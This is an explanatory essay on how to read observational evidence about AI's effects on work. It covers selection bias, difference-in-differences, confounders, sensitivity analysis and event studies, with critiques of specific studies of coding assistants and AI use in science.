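# How to read observational evidence on AI's effects on productivity, errors and safety

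## What a comparison of AI users and non-users measures

Observational evidence on AI is data about people or firms that researchers did not randomly assign to use AI or not. It comes from usage logs, code repositories, company accounts, hospital records and incident reports. Most claims about AI's effects on work rest on this evidence, because people and firms adopt tools when it suits them, and researchers usually study the records afterwards.

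The claims concern four outcomes. Output is the amount of work people do, such as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) a developer opens in a month. An error rate is the share of that work that goes wrong, such as missed tumours or code changes that a team later has to undo. Incidents are harmful events, such as self-driving car crashes, and a count of them means little unless it is divided by the amount of use. The pace of research is the speed at which AI capabilities improve, and the claim about it is that AI now speeds up its own development.

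When a report states that AI users produce more than other people or make fewer errors, the size of the difference can depend a good deal on what they are compared with. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed research on AI at work and found productivity gains of roughly 20–60% in controlled trials, 15–30% in field experiments inside workplaces, and generally less in natural experiments, where an outside event or rule changes who has access to AI. They interpret the decline as a sign that AI is hard to fit into real organisations. But more than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so the studies differ in the work as well as the design, and the differences in productivity gains don't cleanly measure the effect of either.

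### Two outcomes for each person

Y(1) is what a developer would produce in a given month with AI, and Y(0) is what they would produce in the same month without it. The effect of AI on that developer in that month is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), but we can only ever observe one of the two outputs.

The effect on users is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over the people who do use AI. (Economists call it the average treatment effect on the treated.) Users' actual output supplies the first half of it. The second half, what the same users would have produced without AI, is missing, and a comparison with non-users fills the hole with somebody else's output. Ding (2023), in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference*, sets out what follows from that substitution:

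**observed gap = effect on users + the gap that would have existed anyway**

or, with E for an average,

E{Y(1) | users} − E{Y(0) | non-users} = E{Y(1) − Y(0) | users} + ( E{Y(0) | users} − E{Y(0) | non-users} )

The identity holds without any assumptions because it comes from subtracting the users' average output without AI and adding it back. The term in round brackets is the selection bias, which can be positive or negative and of any size.

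A well-known dataset on a job-training programme shows how large selection bias can be. Ding calculates that people who took the training went on to earn $8,506 less than a comparison group who had not. Once the regression accounts for differences in background and past earnings, the estimate becomes a gain of $1,068. The first figure is poor evidence that the training lowered earnings, because the trainees already had poor earning prospects, which was why they were in training.

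### Three comparisons, three answers

At an invented firm, some developers adopt an AI coding tool and others do not. The figures are average pull requests per developer per month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Non-adopters | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Gap | 4 | 5 | +1 |

Comparing adopters with non-adopters afterwards gives 14 − 9 = 5. That difference is the tool's effect only if both groups would have had the same output without it. The "before" column rules that out, since adopters were already 4 ahead when nobody had the tool. Many published comparisons don't report output from before the tool was introduced.

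Comparing the adopters' output before and after adoption gives 14 − 12 = 2. This equals the tool's effect only if their output would have stayed at 12 without it. Ding gives the example of someone whose headache goes away after they take an aspirin, though it might have gone away by itself. The person before the pill and the person after it are two different cases, and nobody saw how the first would have felt with the pill or the second without it. The non-adopters in the invented firm also improved, by 1, so something other than the tool was probably raising output.

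Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change from the adopters' change over the same period, which here gives 2 − 1 = 1. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the adopters would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group. If so, the adopters would have reached 13 without AI, and the 5-point gap consists of a 1-point effect of AI and 4 points that would have existed anyway.

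The method is useful because it allows the groups to differ at the start. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) explains that selection bias is allowed as long as it is the same size in both periods. In the invented firm, the bias has to be 4 both before and after.

Different comparisons of the same real data can give equally conflicting results. In 2014 many US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and others did not. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) uses county death rates among adults aged 20 to 64 as a teaching example. In 2014 the expansion states had about 55 fewer deaths per 100,000 adults than the others, which suggests that the policy saved lives. But their death rate had risen by 9.3 since the year before, which suggests the opposite. The rate in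 the other states had risen by 9.1, and the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.1, close to zero. When the same calculation weights each county by its population, the estimate becomes 2.6 fewer deaths. The unweighted estimate describes the average county and the weighted one describes the average adult. A study of AI that averages over teams will likewise differ from one that averages over developers.

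### What parallel trends asks for

No one can test the parallel trends assumption directly because, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out, it concerns what adopters would have done later without the treatment, which never happened. Researchers often check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. This helps, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence.

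The assumption is most doubtful where people choose when to adopt. Baker and colleagues separate two cases. If adoption depends on something permanent, such as being a fast developer, the difference is present in both periods and subtracts out. If it depends on something temporary, the difference may not subtract out. A developer who installs the tool at the start of a busy month would have opened more pull requests that month anyway, but difference-in-differences will include that increase in the tool's estimated effect. Researchers call this false effect "activity bias".

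The estimate also depends on whether changes are measured in counts or percentages, because trends that are parallel in counts are usually not parallel in percentages. The invented non-adopters went from 8 to 9, a rise of 1 pull request or 12.5%. If adopters would also have added 1 without AI, they would have reached 13, and the effect is 1. If they would have grown by 12.5%, they would have reached 13.5, and the effect is 0.5. The table gives no reason to prefer either assumption. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) makes the same point about wages and their logarithms. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that, partly for this reason, difference-in-differences should not in general count as a quasi-experimental design. That seems a dispute about a label, but the problem matters in practice whenever the groups start far apart, as AI adopters and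 non-adopters often do.

The estimate also depends on two conditions that often go unstated. First, the tool must have no effect before it arrives. If developers save up tedious jobs for the week they get access, their "before" figure is too low and the estimate is too high. Second, one person's use must not change another's output. If non-adopters lose time reviewing the adopters' extra code, their output falls and the estimate is again too high. If they pick up tricks from colleagues who use the tool, their output rises and the estimate is too low.

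### Confounders, selection into adoption and novelty

A confounder is something that affects both who uses AI and the outcome, and so creates a difference between users and non-users that AI did not cause. Experience is a confounder if senior developers adopt AI sooner and would write more code even without it.

Selection into adoption means that some people and teams are more likely than others to take up AI, and more likely to use it for some tasks and at some moments. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, linked OpenAI's records of its ChatGPT Enterprise customers to the accounts of US public companies. The median adopter had revenue of $2.3 billion, against $210 million for the median non-adopter. Firms with higher revenue per employee were also more likely to adopt in the following period, even after allowing for size and industry. If adopters later show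 higher revenue per employee than non-adopters, at least part of that difference will therefore have existed before adoption. Chatterji and colleagues also note that the non-adopters may use another company's models, or ChatGPT outside an enterprise account.

Among individuals, the direction of the bias is less certain. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8% of Korean workers used generative AI for their work, with adoption rising with income and declining with age. If income is a sign of productivity, users would be more productive than non-users even without AI. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) treats it as widely accepted that older and more experienced people are less likely to try generative AI. Where experience improves work, the stronger workers are then more likely to be non-users, and a simple comparison will understate AI's effect.

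Task selection distorts comparisons of error rates most. An old study of kidney stones, which Ding reworks, compared open surgery with a less invasive puncture. The puncture succeeded more often overall, in 83% of cases against 78%, but open surgery succeeded more often with both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because large stones were harder to treat, and surgeons had used it on 77% of the patients with large stones but only 24% of those with small ones. Similarly, a team that gives its easy cases to AI will record a low error rate for AI whether or not AI handles them well.

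People may also choose to use AI where it helps them. Ding simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their scores by about half a point on average. If a doctor knew how each patient would respond and treated only those who would not be harmed, the treated patients would score 2.17 points above the rest in the simulation. The exact expected gap is about 2.29 points, of which 0.64 is the treatment's benefit to those treated and 1.65 is the lead they would have had without it. Developers who have learned where a tool helps are a little like that doctor. Their gain is real, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the firm told everyone to use the tool for everything.

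A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that happens because a tool is new and fades as people get used to it. A team might try a new assistant on everything for a fortnight, then end up using it for only two or three tasks.

### What to adjust for, and what to leave alone

The usual remedy for a confounder is to compare like with like, such as senior users with senior non-users and junior users with junior non-users. This works to the extent that the records include the confounders, and they seldom include some, such as enthusiasm. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows why adjusting for every available variable can make an estimate worse.

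Some variables, known as mediators, are steps through which AI has its effect. Suppose the whole gain of 1 pull request in the invented firm comes from AI cutting the time developers spend on debugging. An analyst who compares only adopters and non-adopters with equal debugging hours will find no effect, because that comparison excludes the time savings that produced the gain. An estimate of the tool's total effect should adjust for experience, which comes before adoption, but not for debugging time, which comes after it. Both variables can correlate with AI use and output, so telling them apart requires knowing how the work happens.

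Other variables are consequences of AI use, and restricting the data to certain values of them can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the full data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the classic example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those who have one disease are less likely to have the other, although the two are unrelated in the population at large. The same can happen with code. Suppose a firm has 100 code changes written with AI and 100 written by hand, and 10 in each set have a serious bug. The firm audits every AI-written change, plus any other change that turned out to have a serious bug. The audit file then holds 100 AI-written changes, 10 of them buggy, and 10 handwritten ones, all of them buggy. The bug rate in that file is 10% with AI and 100% without it, although the true rate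 is 10% for both.

### Why random assignment works

If a coin toss decides who gets the tool, access doesn't depend on anything about the developers, including their speed, workload and enthusiasm. Both groups would have had the same average output without AI, so the second term of the decomposition is zero and the observed gap is the effect. Random assignment balances traits that nobody measured as well as those in the records, which no adjustment can guarantee.

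Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but in a single trial with twenty developers it may well put most of the fast ones in one group. Such imbalances shrink as trials get larger, and the margin of error on a trial's result allows for them.

Suppose half the developers in the invented firm would choose to adopt AI and half would not. Without AI, the adopters would average 13 pull requests in the second period and the others 9, so a randomly assigned group without the tool would be expected to average 11. If AI adds 1 pull request for every developer, the group with the tool would average 12, and the trial would measure an effect of 1. If AI adds 1 for the adopters and nothing for the others, the trial would measure an effect of 0.5. Both results are correct for the workforce as a whole, but in the second case the effect on the adopters is 1.

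Random assignment makes the groups in a trial comparable, but it doesn't remove the effects of novelty, because the tool is still new to the group that gets it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment on Microsoft's news homepage, where a button that opened the Outlook website was replaced for some users by one that opened a mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the difference shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers think people had been clicking in confusion, expecting the old behaviour. They also describe the opposite pattern, primacy, in which engagement grows as people get used to a change. A short trial of an AI tool can therefore overstate or understate its lasting effect.

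## Comparing people who use AI a lot with people who use it little

When everyone at a firm has access to an AI tool, there is no group without it to compare against, so researchers often compare heavy users with light users. This is easy to do because the tool's logs already record usage. But with equal access, differences in use come from people's own choices and circumstances, which may also affect their output.

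### Heavy and light users at one company

In *Intuition to Evidence*, Kumar, Khare and colleagues (2025) studied 300 engineers at their own company, which had built a coding assistant called DeputyDev. They took the 30 heaviest and 30 lightest users and compared the lines of code each group shipped from January to March 2025, around the launch of the code-writing feature, with the lines it shipped from May to July.

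| | Lines before | Lines after | Reported change | AI-written lines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 heaviest users | 168,676 | 272,191 | +61.3% | about 150,000 |
| 30 lightest users | 253,332 | 224,282 | −11.4% | under 200 |

The difference between the two changes is 72.7 percentage points, which Kumar and colleagues call "a robust treatment effect". That is more than twice the top of the range that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give for field experiments.

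The main problem is that usage after the launch determined each engineer's group. Heavy users had to keep using the tool, DeputyDev, throughout the period, while the light group's use was inconsistent or declining. Suppose an engineer took leave in June or moved from coding to planning. She would have shipped less code and sent fewer requests to a coding assistant, which would tend to put her in the light group. Her slow summer would count as evidence of what happens without AI. An engineer who began building a new product in May would tend to land in the heavy group for the opposite reason. The two groups' output would therefore diverge even if DeputyDev had no effect.

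The light users' decline is a sign that something like this happened. Their output fell by 11.4%, but they accepted fewer than 200 AI-written lines between them, so the assistant can hardly have caused the fall. It may be noise, since its p-value is 0.08 (if nothing had really changed, a difference at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time), or something else may have lowered their output. In either case, subtracting the light users' change from the heavy users' change adds 11.4 points to the estimated benefit of AI.

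The outcome, lines of code, also partly measures AI use. About 150,000 of the heavy users' later lines came from DeputyDev. Without those, their output fell by 28%, from 168,676 lines to roughly 122,000. The AI-written lines may have accomplished more than the missing lines would have. But if the assistant needs more lines than a person to build the same feature, the count will rise even when no extra work is done.

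Kumar and colleagues list eight other explanations that they believe they have addressed. They say that matching the groups on past output controls for ability, but the light users had shipped 50% more code at the start. They also say that the heavy users were not stronger performers beforehand. That is true, since they had shipped less code, but it doesn't establish parallel trends. The heavy users could, for example, have included more people who were still learning the job and would have improved anyway.

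The DeputyDev study argues that both groups lived through the same months, but this only removes influences that affected both equally. It says that teams and projects were balanced but reports no figures, and projects that look alike in January can be at different stages by May. It also cites consistent measurement, but the same line count can mean something different once a machine writes many of the lines. To rule out differences in motivation, it cites a survey, but the reported results are about DeputyDev itself, and engineers answered in July, after months of using the tool or not using it.

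Their last two defences, that everyone had identical training and equal access, make the problem worse. If training and access were the same for everyone, something about the engineers or their work must explain why some used AI a lot and others used it little.

The company's other headline result, a 31.8% fall in review time, has a different flaw, which is that the baseline period already includes the AI reviewer. The result compares September 2024 to February 2025 with the following six months, but the reviewer had been running since September 2024. An earlier A/B experiment at the company, cited by Kumar and colleagues, found that the reviewer cut average review time by 23%.

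At this company the heavy users started with lower output, but elsewhere the people who took up AI started with higher output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that early adopters at another firm were already nearly two standard deviations above other developers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers who had been opening at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying a new AI tool than those who had opened none. Since the bias can go either way, no standard correction will fix a comparison of heavy and light users.

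### Comparing engineers with themselves

One way to avoid comparing different people is to compare each person's heavy weeks with their own light weeks. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, did this for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They counted each engineer's weekly interactions with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and divided the weeks into four levels: zero, low (1–41), moderate (42–164) and high (165 or more). Their model is

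ln(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + 0.021 × coding hours + 0.031 × browser hours + usage level

The "engineer" term is a separate constant for each person (a fixed effect). It absorbs everything about them that stayed the same over the period, such as skill or coding style. The "week" term absorbs whatever affected everyone at once, such as public holidays. The usage terms of 0.190, 0.332 and 0.340 correspond to 21%, 39% and 41% more pull requests than in the same engineer's zero-use weeks, for the same number of coding and browser hours.

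Fixed effects don't control for things that change from week to week, such as workload. Suppose a developer has 20 quiet weeks and 20 busy ones. She opens 2 pull requests in each quiet week and 4 in each busy week, whether or not she uses AI. She uses it in 5 of the quiet weeks and 15 of the busy ones. Her AI weeks average (5 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 20 = 3.5 pull requests, and her other weeks average 2.5. She therefore opens 40% more pull requests in her AI weeks than in her other weeks, even though AI has no effect on her output.

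Heilman and colleagues control for coding hours to address this. If hours measured busyness perfectly, the model would compare equally busy weeks, and the false 40% would disappear. But an engineer can spend thirty hours on ten quick fixes or on one hard bug, and the ten fixes will produce far more pull requests.

Writing more code may also cause higher measured AI use, rather than the reverse. Copilot offers suggestions as people type, and the usage count includes those suggestions, so it partly measures how much code someone wrote. Ten hours of writing new code will generate more suggestions than ten hours of reading old code, and will probably lead to more pull requests as well.

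For the same reason, the steady rise in pull requests with AI use isn't strong evidence that AI causes the increase. Researchers often treat this pattern, called a dose-response relationship, as a sign of causation, but busy weeks could produce it too. Heilman and colleagues point out that the gain levels off between moderate and high use, as it would with diminishing returns. But in their data, pull requests also level off as coding hours rise, so a hidden confounder that works like effort could produce the same pattern.

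They ran seven checks. In one, they counted days of use instead of interactions and found a similar pattern, with 54% more pull requests at the top level. The other six each tested a rival explanation.

| Rival explanation | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General enthusiasm for AI that week | Use of AI in Word, Teams and other office software | Almost no link with pull requests |
| A busy week for the whole team | Teammates' pull requests | Only 1–2% higher |
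| Less time spent on reviews | Reviews of colleagues' code | These rose too |
| A productive spell lasting several weeks | Copilot use in the week before and the week after | No positive link |
| Work split into smaller pieces | Pull requests touching seven or more files | +11%, +47%, +70% |
| A shift to settings and documentation | All other pull requests | +21%, +51%, +58% |

The results for teammates and for large pull requests are the most useful because they make two obvious explanations unlikely. The review result is harder to interpret. It is evidence against the idea that engineers merely moved time from reviewing to writing, but an unusually productive week would also produce more reviews and more pull requests in the same hours. Heilman and colleagues accept that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could still explain the pattern, and that only a randomised experiment could settle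 the question.

They also describe their estimate as conservative, because coding hours are partly a mediator if Copilot saves time. So one bias probably pushes the 41% up and another probably pushes it down, and the data aren't enough to tell which is larger.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues applied the same approach to command-line agents, which carry out coding tasks from a terminal. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. This model doesn't hold coding hours constant, and an engineer who takes two days off will usually use AI on fewer days and merge fewer pull requests. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association. When they instead compared adopters with a forecast based on engineers who never used the agents, the gain was 24%.

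### Scientists who publish more

Researchers usually have no usage logs for scientists, so they infer AI use from published papers. This creates a problem because a scientist has to publish something to count as a user.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study accepted by *Nature*, analysed 41.3 million natural-science papers published since 1980. The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI methods, mostly older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots. They counted any scientist with at least one such paper as an AI adopter. Adopters published 3.02 times more papers a year than other scientists.

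The more papers someone writes, the more likely it is that at least one uses AI. Hao and colleagues classified 0.75% of papers as using AI. If every paper had that chance, independently of who wrote it, someone with 5 papers would have a 4% chance of counting as an adopter and someone with 50 papers a 31% chance. In a field where half the researchers had 5 papers and half had 50, adopters would average 45 papers and non-adopters 24, so adopters would look almost twice as productive even though AI made no difference to anyone's output.

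Hao and colleagues tried to deal with selection by comparing scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters published 9.61% more papers. This gap is much smaller than the raw one, but it may still overstate AI's effect, because the comparison group includes only people who never published an AI paper, and prolific scientists are less likely to meet that condition. Hao and colleagues conclude from this comparison that AI contributes to the advantage, but say they cannot fully identify a causal link.

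In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied the use of chatbots for writing. They ran a detector on the abstracts of preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and dated each author's adoption from the first abstract flagged as machine-assisted. They used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science and law).

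The adoption date is the weak point because every adopter was active enough to post a paper at that moment, while someone in the comparison group may have been between projects. An author entering a productive year also has more chances to trigger the detector. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date may depend on productivity and that they don't establish causation. A separate analysis of 1.1 million papers, in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), found direct evidence of selection, with more signs of AI-modified text in papers whose first authors post preprints more often.

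One of their results suggests that part of the gain is real. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, against 40.0% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Chatbots should be most useful to people who find it hardest to write in English. The dating problem could explain this difference only if it were worse for the first group, which is possible but less obvious.

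### Google's survey of software workers

When a survey measures both AI use and performance, the two may be linked simply because the same person reported both. Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 people for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), and 90% said they used AI at work. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) quotes the report's central estimate that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will report higher personal effectiveness but also more instability, meaning software changes that fail or need fixing.

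Holding traits and processes equal adjusts only for what the survey asked about, and not, for instance, for a general tendency to answer cheerfully, which could raise both reported AI use and reported effectiveness. Developers can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Cheerfulness is a less likely explanation for the instability result, because cheerful people have no obvious reason to report more failures. But a team under pressure to release quickly might both use AI more and break things more often.

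DORA's Nathen Harvey nevertheless describes the findings in causal terms in *DORA 2025*: "AI improves throughput, but often at the cost of stability" (Harvey, 2025). A year earlier, the link between AI use and throughput (how fast teams deliver changes) had been negative. Better tools could have reversed it, but so could a change in who the light users were, since the share of respondents using AI had also grown.

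### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No study can show that it has measured every confounder. Sensitivity analysis instead works out how strong a missing one would have to be to explain the whole result. Suppose a confounder is A times as common among users as among non-users and multiplies the outcome by B. By itself, it can create an apparent ratio between the two groups of at most

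A × B / (A + B − 1)

In the invented developer's records, 75% of AI weeks and 25% of non-AI weeks were busy, so A is 3. Busy weeks had twice as many pull requests as quiet weeks, so B is 2. The maximum is (3 × 2) / (3 + 2 − 1) = 1.5, and the false ratio was 1.4.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the strength a confounder would need if A and B were equal. Setting both to E and the maximum to the observed ratio, RR, gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), and solving for E gives

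**E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))**

If users produce twice as much as non-users, the E-value is 2 + √2 = 3.41. A confounder that was 3.41 times as common among users and also multiplied output by 3.41 could account for the whole difference. If the confounder's link to either AI use or output were weaker, its link to the other would have to be stronger. For ratios below 1, the formula uses 1/RR.

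The ratio of 1.405 that Heilman and colleagues found has an E-value of 2.16. In their model, multiplying pull requests by 2.16 would take about 37 extra hours of coding in a week, so a confounder that worked like effort would have to be very strong to explain the ratio. The kind of task seems a more plausible confounder. A week of small fixes could easily produce more than twice as many pull requests as a week spent on one hard problem, but to explain the ratio, such weeks would also have to be about twice as common when Copilot use is high.

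The E-value cannot show whether a confounder of the required strength exists. It depends only on the size of the ratio, so a careful study and a careless one with the same ratio get the same E-value. It also doesn't account for reverse causation or a flawed definition of who counts as a user. The raw gap between scientists, treated as a ratio of 3.02, has a high E-value of 5.49, even though part of that gap could come from prolific scientists having more chances to count as adopters. The 9.61% difference that remained after matching has an E-value of only 1.42.

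## Tracking developers before and after they adopt a tool

An event study follows people before and after the day they first used a tool, with a separate estimate for each week. The weekly estimates can show whether a gain appeared at once, built up slowly or had vanished by the second month, which a single overall average can't. The evidence is still observational because people chose when to start using the tool.

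### How an event study works

Researchers first number each developer's weeks relative to adoption, with week 0 as the week the developer adopted the tool. They can then average the week 5 data for someone who started in June and someone who started in October.

Next, the researchers match each adopter with a non-adopter who had similar output in the weeks before the adoption. They also assign the non-adopter a week 0, although that person adopted nothing that week.

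The estimate for each week is the gap between adopter and match, measured against what was normal for each of them. In simplified form,

**effect in week k = average of (adopter's output in week k ÷ adopter's usual output − match's output in week k ÷ match's usual output)**

where usual output is the person's weekly average before week 0. Suppose an adopter goes from 10 commits a week to 15 in week 8 (a commit is a saved set of code changes), while her match goes from 8 to 8.8. She is at 1.5 times her usual output and the match is at 1.1 times, so this pair's estimate for week 8 is 0.4, a gain of 40%. This is difference-in-differences, repeated for every week.

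The estimates for the weeks before adoption serve as a check. They should be close to zero, because the tool can't have had an effect yet. If adopters were already pulling ahead in week −6, they might well have kept doing so without the tool. If the estimates are flat before adoption, researchers usually read the estimates after adoption as the tool's effect.

But a flat trend before adoption can't rule out another cause that begins on the adoption date itself. Suppose a developer makes about 10 commits a week for three months. Then one Monday her manager asks her to build a new product, and she installs a coding agent that morning because a new project is a good occasion to try one. The new project doubles her output. The chart shows a flat line followed by a jump at week 0, just as it would if the agent had doubled her output. More data from before adoption wouldn't reveal this activity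 bias, because the project didn't exist then.

Part of the flatness also comes from the calculation. Dividing each person's output by their own average before adoption makes both groups average 1 over that period, regardless of their actual output, so only the slope before adoption is informative.

### More than 100,000 developers on GitHub

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, applied this method to more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub's own AI tools. They studied autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request.

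No single record shows when a person began using AI, so they dated adoption differently for each tool.

| Tool | What marks the adoption date |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot autocomplete (2022) | Start of the subscription |
| GitHub Copilot's interactive agent (2025) | First use in Microsoft's data |
| Claude Code (2025) | First commit to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for it |
| OpenAI Codex and Copilot's autonomous agent (2025) | First pull request the agent created |

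Some of these marks are themselves pieces of work, like the preprint used to date a scientist's adoption. Adopters are then active in week 0 by definition, while their matches may not be. Demirer and colleagues therefore accepted only matches who had opened a pull request on the same calendar date. For the two tools dated from Microsoft's records, they required both adopter and match to have made a commit and opened a pull request in week 0.

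The researchers matched each adopter with a developer observed one year earlier. For example, they paired someone who started using Claude Code on 10 September 2025 with someone who opened a pull request on 10 September 2024. They picked the eligible candidate whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

The paper gives two reasons for using a comparison from a year earlier. By 2025, many developers were using AI without leaving any trace in public code, so a group of apparent non-users would have included hidden users and made the effect look too small. Developers who really were avoiding AI by then may have been less active in ways the records don't show, which would have made the effect look too large. Using the same date a year earlier also keeps holidays and school terms lined up.

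In weeks 21–30 after adoption, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and interactive agents raised them by 109%. Autonomous agents added commits equal to 34% of the developer's usual number. The paper's headline figure of 180% is roughly the sum of these three estimates, although the 36% comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025. Trends before adoption were flat. The autocomplete result is also compatible with field experiments. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found a 26% increase in completed tasks. This gives some reassurance about the method, but less about the agent estimates, since people may have had different reasons for adopting agents.

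These are averages of individual percentages, so a person who rarely codes counts as much as one who codes all day. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. The gains in the study were largest among the least active developers. When the researchers used raw counts instead, they found that the most active tenth of developers made only 12% more commits with interactive agents. The 109% is therefore a poor guide to how much more code a firm of full-time programmers would write.

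### Two tools that contain no AI

Requiring the match to be active on the same date removes some activity bias, but probably not all of it, because developers open pull requests routinely but may set up a new tool when they are about to start something big. To see how much bias was left, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra collaboration features, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine. They dated Docker adoption from a developer's first commit to a Docker configuration file, much as they did for Claude Code.

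| Change in commits | Week of adoption | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Pro | +137% | +14% |
| Docker | +413% | +23% |
| Autocomplete | +87% | +36% |
| Interactive agents | +259% | +109% |
| Autonomous agents | +554% | +34% |

Spikes in the week of adoption mostly reflect what people were doing when they adopted the tool. Judged by that week alone, Docker would seem to do more for programmers than interactive AI agents do. In the same week, interactive agents appear to lower pull requests by 142.5% of their usual level, which can't be a real fall because nobody can open fewer than zero. The likely cause is that the matched comparison developers were picked because they opened a pull request at that moment.

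The spikes for the two non-AI tools, GitHub Pro and Docker, faded within about five weeks. The remaining increase for GitHub Pro was 14%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Docker's was 23%, which is statistically significant, but Docker may really help, and some of its 2025 adopters were probably using AI as well. Demirer and colleagues therefore treat 23% as an upper bound on activity bias, which would leave at least 86 of the 109 points as a real effect of interactive agents.

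That bound depends on AI adopters having no more activity bias than Docker adopters, and they might have more. Adding Docker can be a chore halfway through a project, whereas someone planning a large new project may install an agent on the first day and stay busy for the next six months. The placebo tests make it unlikely that activity bias explains the whole 109%, but they don't establish how large the bias is.

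The tests are less reassuring for autocomplete, whose 36% is only 13 points above Docker's figure and 22 above GitHub Pro's. The GitHub Pro estimate is also based on fewer than 1,200 subscribers. This comparison alone would be weak evidence that autocomplete raised output, and the field experiments provide stronger evidence.

### What a comparison with the previous year can miss

Matching a 2025 adopter with a developer from 2024 can bias the estimate if output rose faster during 2025 than during 2024 for reasons other than the agent. A higher level of output in 2025 isn't a problem in itself, because the method compares each person with their own recent past. Suppose that, without any coding agent, the typical adopter's output would have grown by 15% over the 30 weeks after adoption, and that the matches' output grew by 5% over the same weeks a year earlier. The estimated effect of the agent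 would then include the extra 10 points.

Several things could explain such a difference. Chatbots improved during 2025, and adopters could use them alongside the agent. Employers may have raised their targets. People may also have moved work from private projects to public ones, which would make them seem more productive because the study counts only public projects. In November 2025, the public records identified only 24% of the people who used Copilot's autonomous agent, and showed 73% of those people's agent use.

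Demirer and colleagues went back a year for their matches, partly to avoid comparing adopters with less active developers, but they also required that a match never adopt any of the tools in the study. Someone who was losing interest in programming in late 2024 was less likely to take up an agent in 2025, and so more likely to qualify as a match. As that person's output declined, the adopter's would look better by comparison. The researchers exclude the weeks after a person's last commit in the study window, which accounts for people who stopped but not for people who were slowing down.

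Docker provides a check on both problems because its adopters also came from 2025 and their matches from 2024, chosen under the same rules. A general surge in 2025, or a pool of matches whose activity was declining, should have raised the Docker estimate too. That estimate was 23%, including any such effects. GitHub Pro doesn't provide the same check because its subscribers joined in 2022. The Docker comparison can't rule out a change that affected people who took up AI agents in 2025 but not people who took up Docker. For example, some people may have chosen an AI tool for new AI-related projects that they were going to start anyway.

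### Novelty, practice and better models

The later path shows how the gain in commits changed as the tools became familiar.

| | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +61% | +40% | +36% |
| Interactive agents | +115% | +90% | +109% |
| Claude Code alone | +186% | +140% | +199% |
| Autonomous agents | +85% | +44% | +34% |

A novelty effect would explain why autocomplete's gain shrank by two fifths. Activity bias would produce the same decline if developers adopted the tool during a busy spell, because the spell would end whether or not the tool helped. Demirer and colleagues warn that either could distort the first ten weeks, and they prefer the estimates from weeks 21–30. Waiting removes much of both biases, so researchers don't have to tell them apart. A firm that extrapolates from a two-month test may carry both biases into its forecast, because the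 whole test falls within those first ten weeks.

The gain from using agents dipped and then recovered, and neither novelty nor a busy spell would cause a recovery. People may have become better at using the agents, or the AI models inside the agents may have improved. The average may instead have changed because it covered different people. The analysis stops at the start of February 2026, so only people who had adopted agents by about early September 2025 could contribute to the estimates for weeks 21–30. If early adopters gained more than later ones, the average would rise over time even if no individual's gain did.

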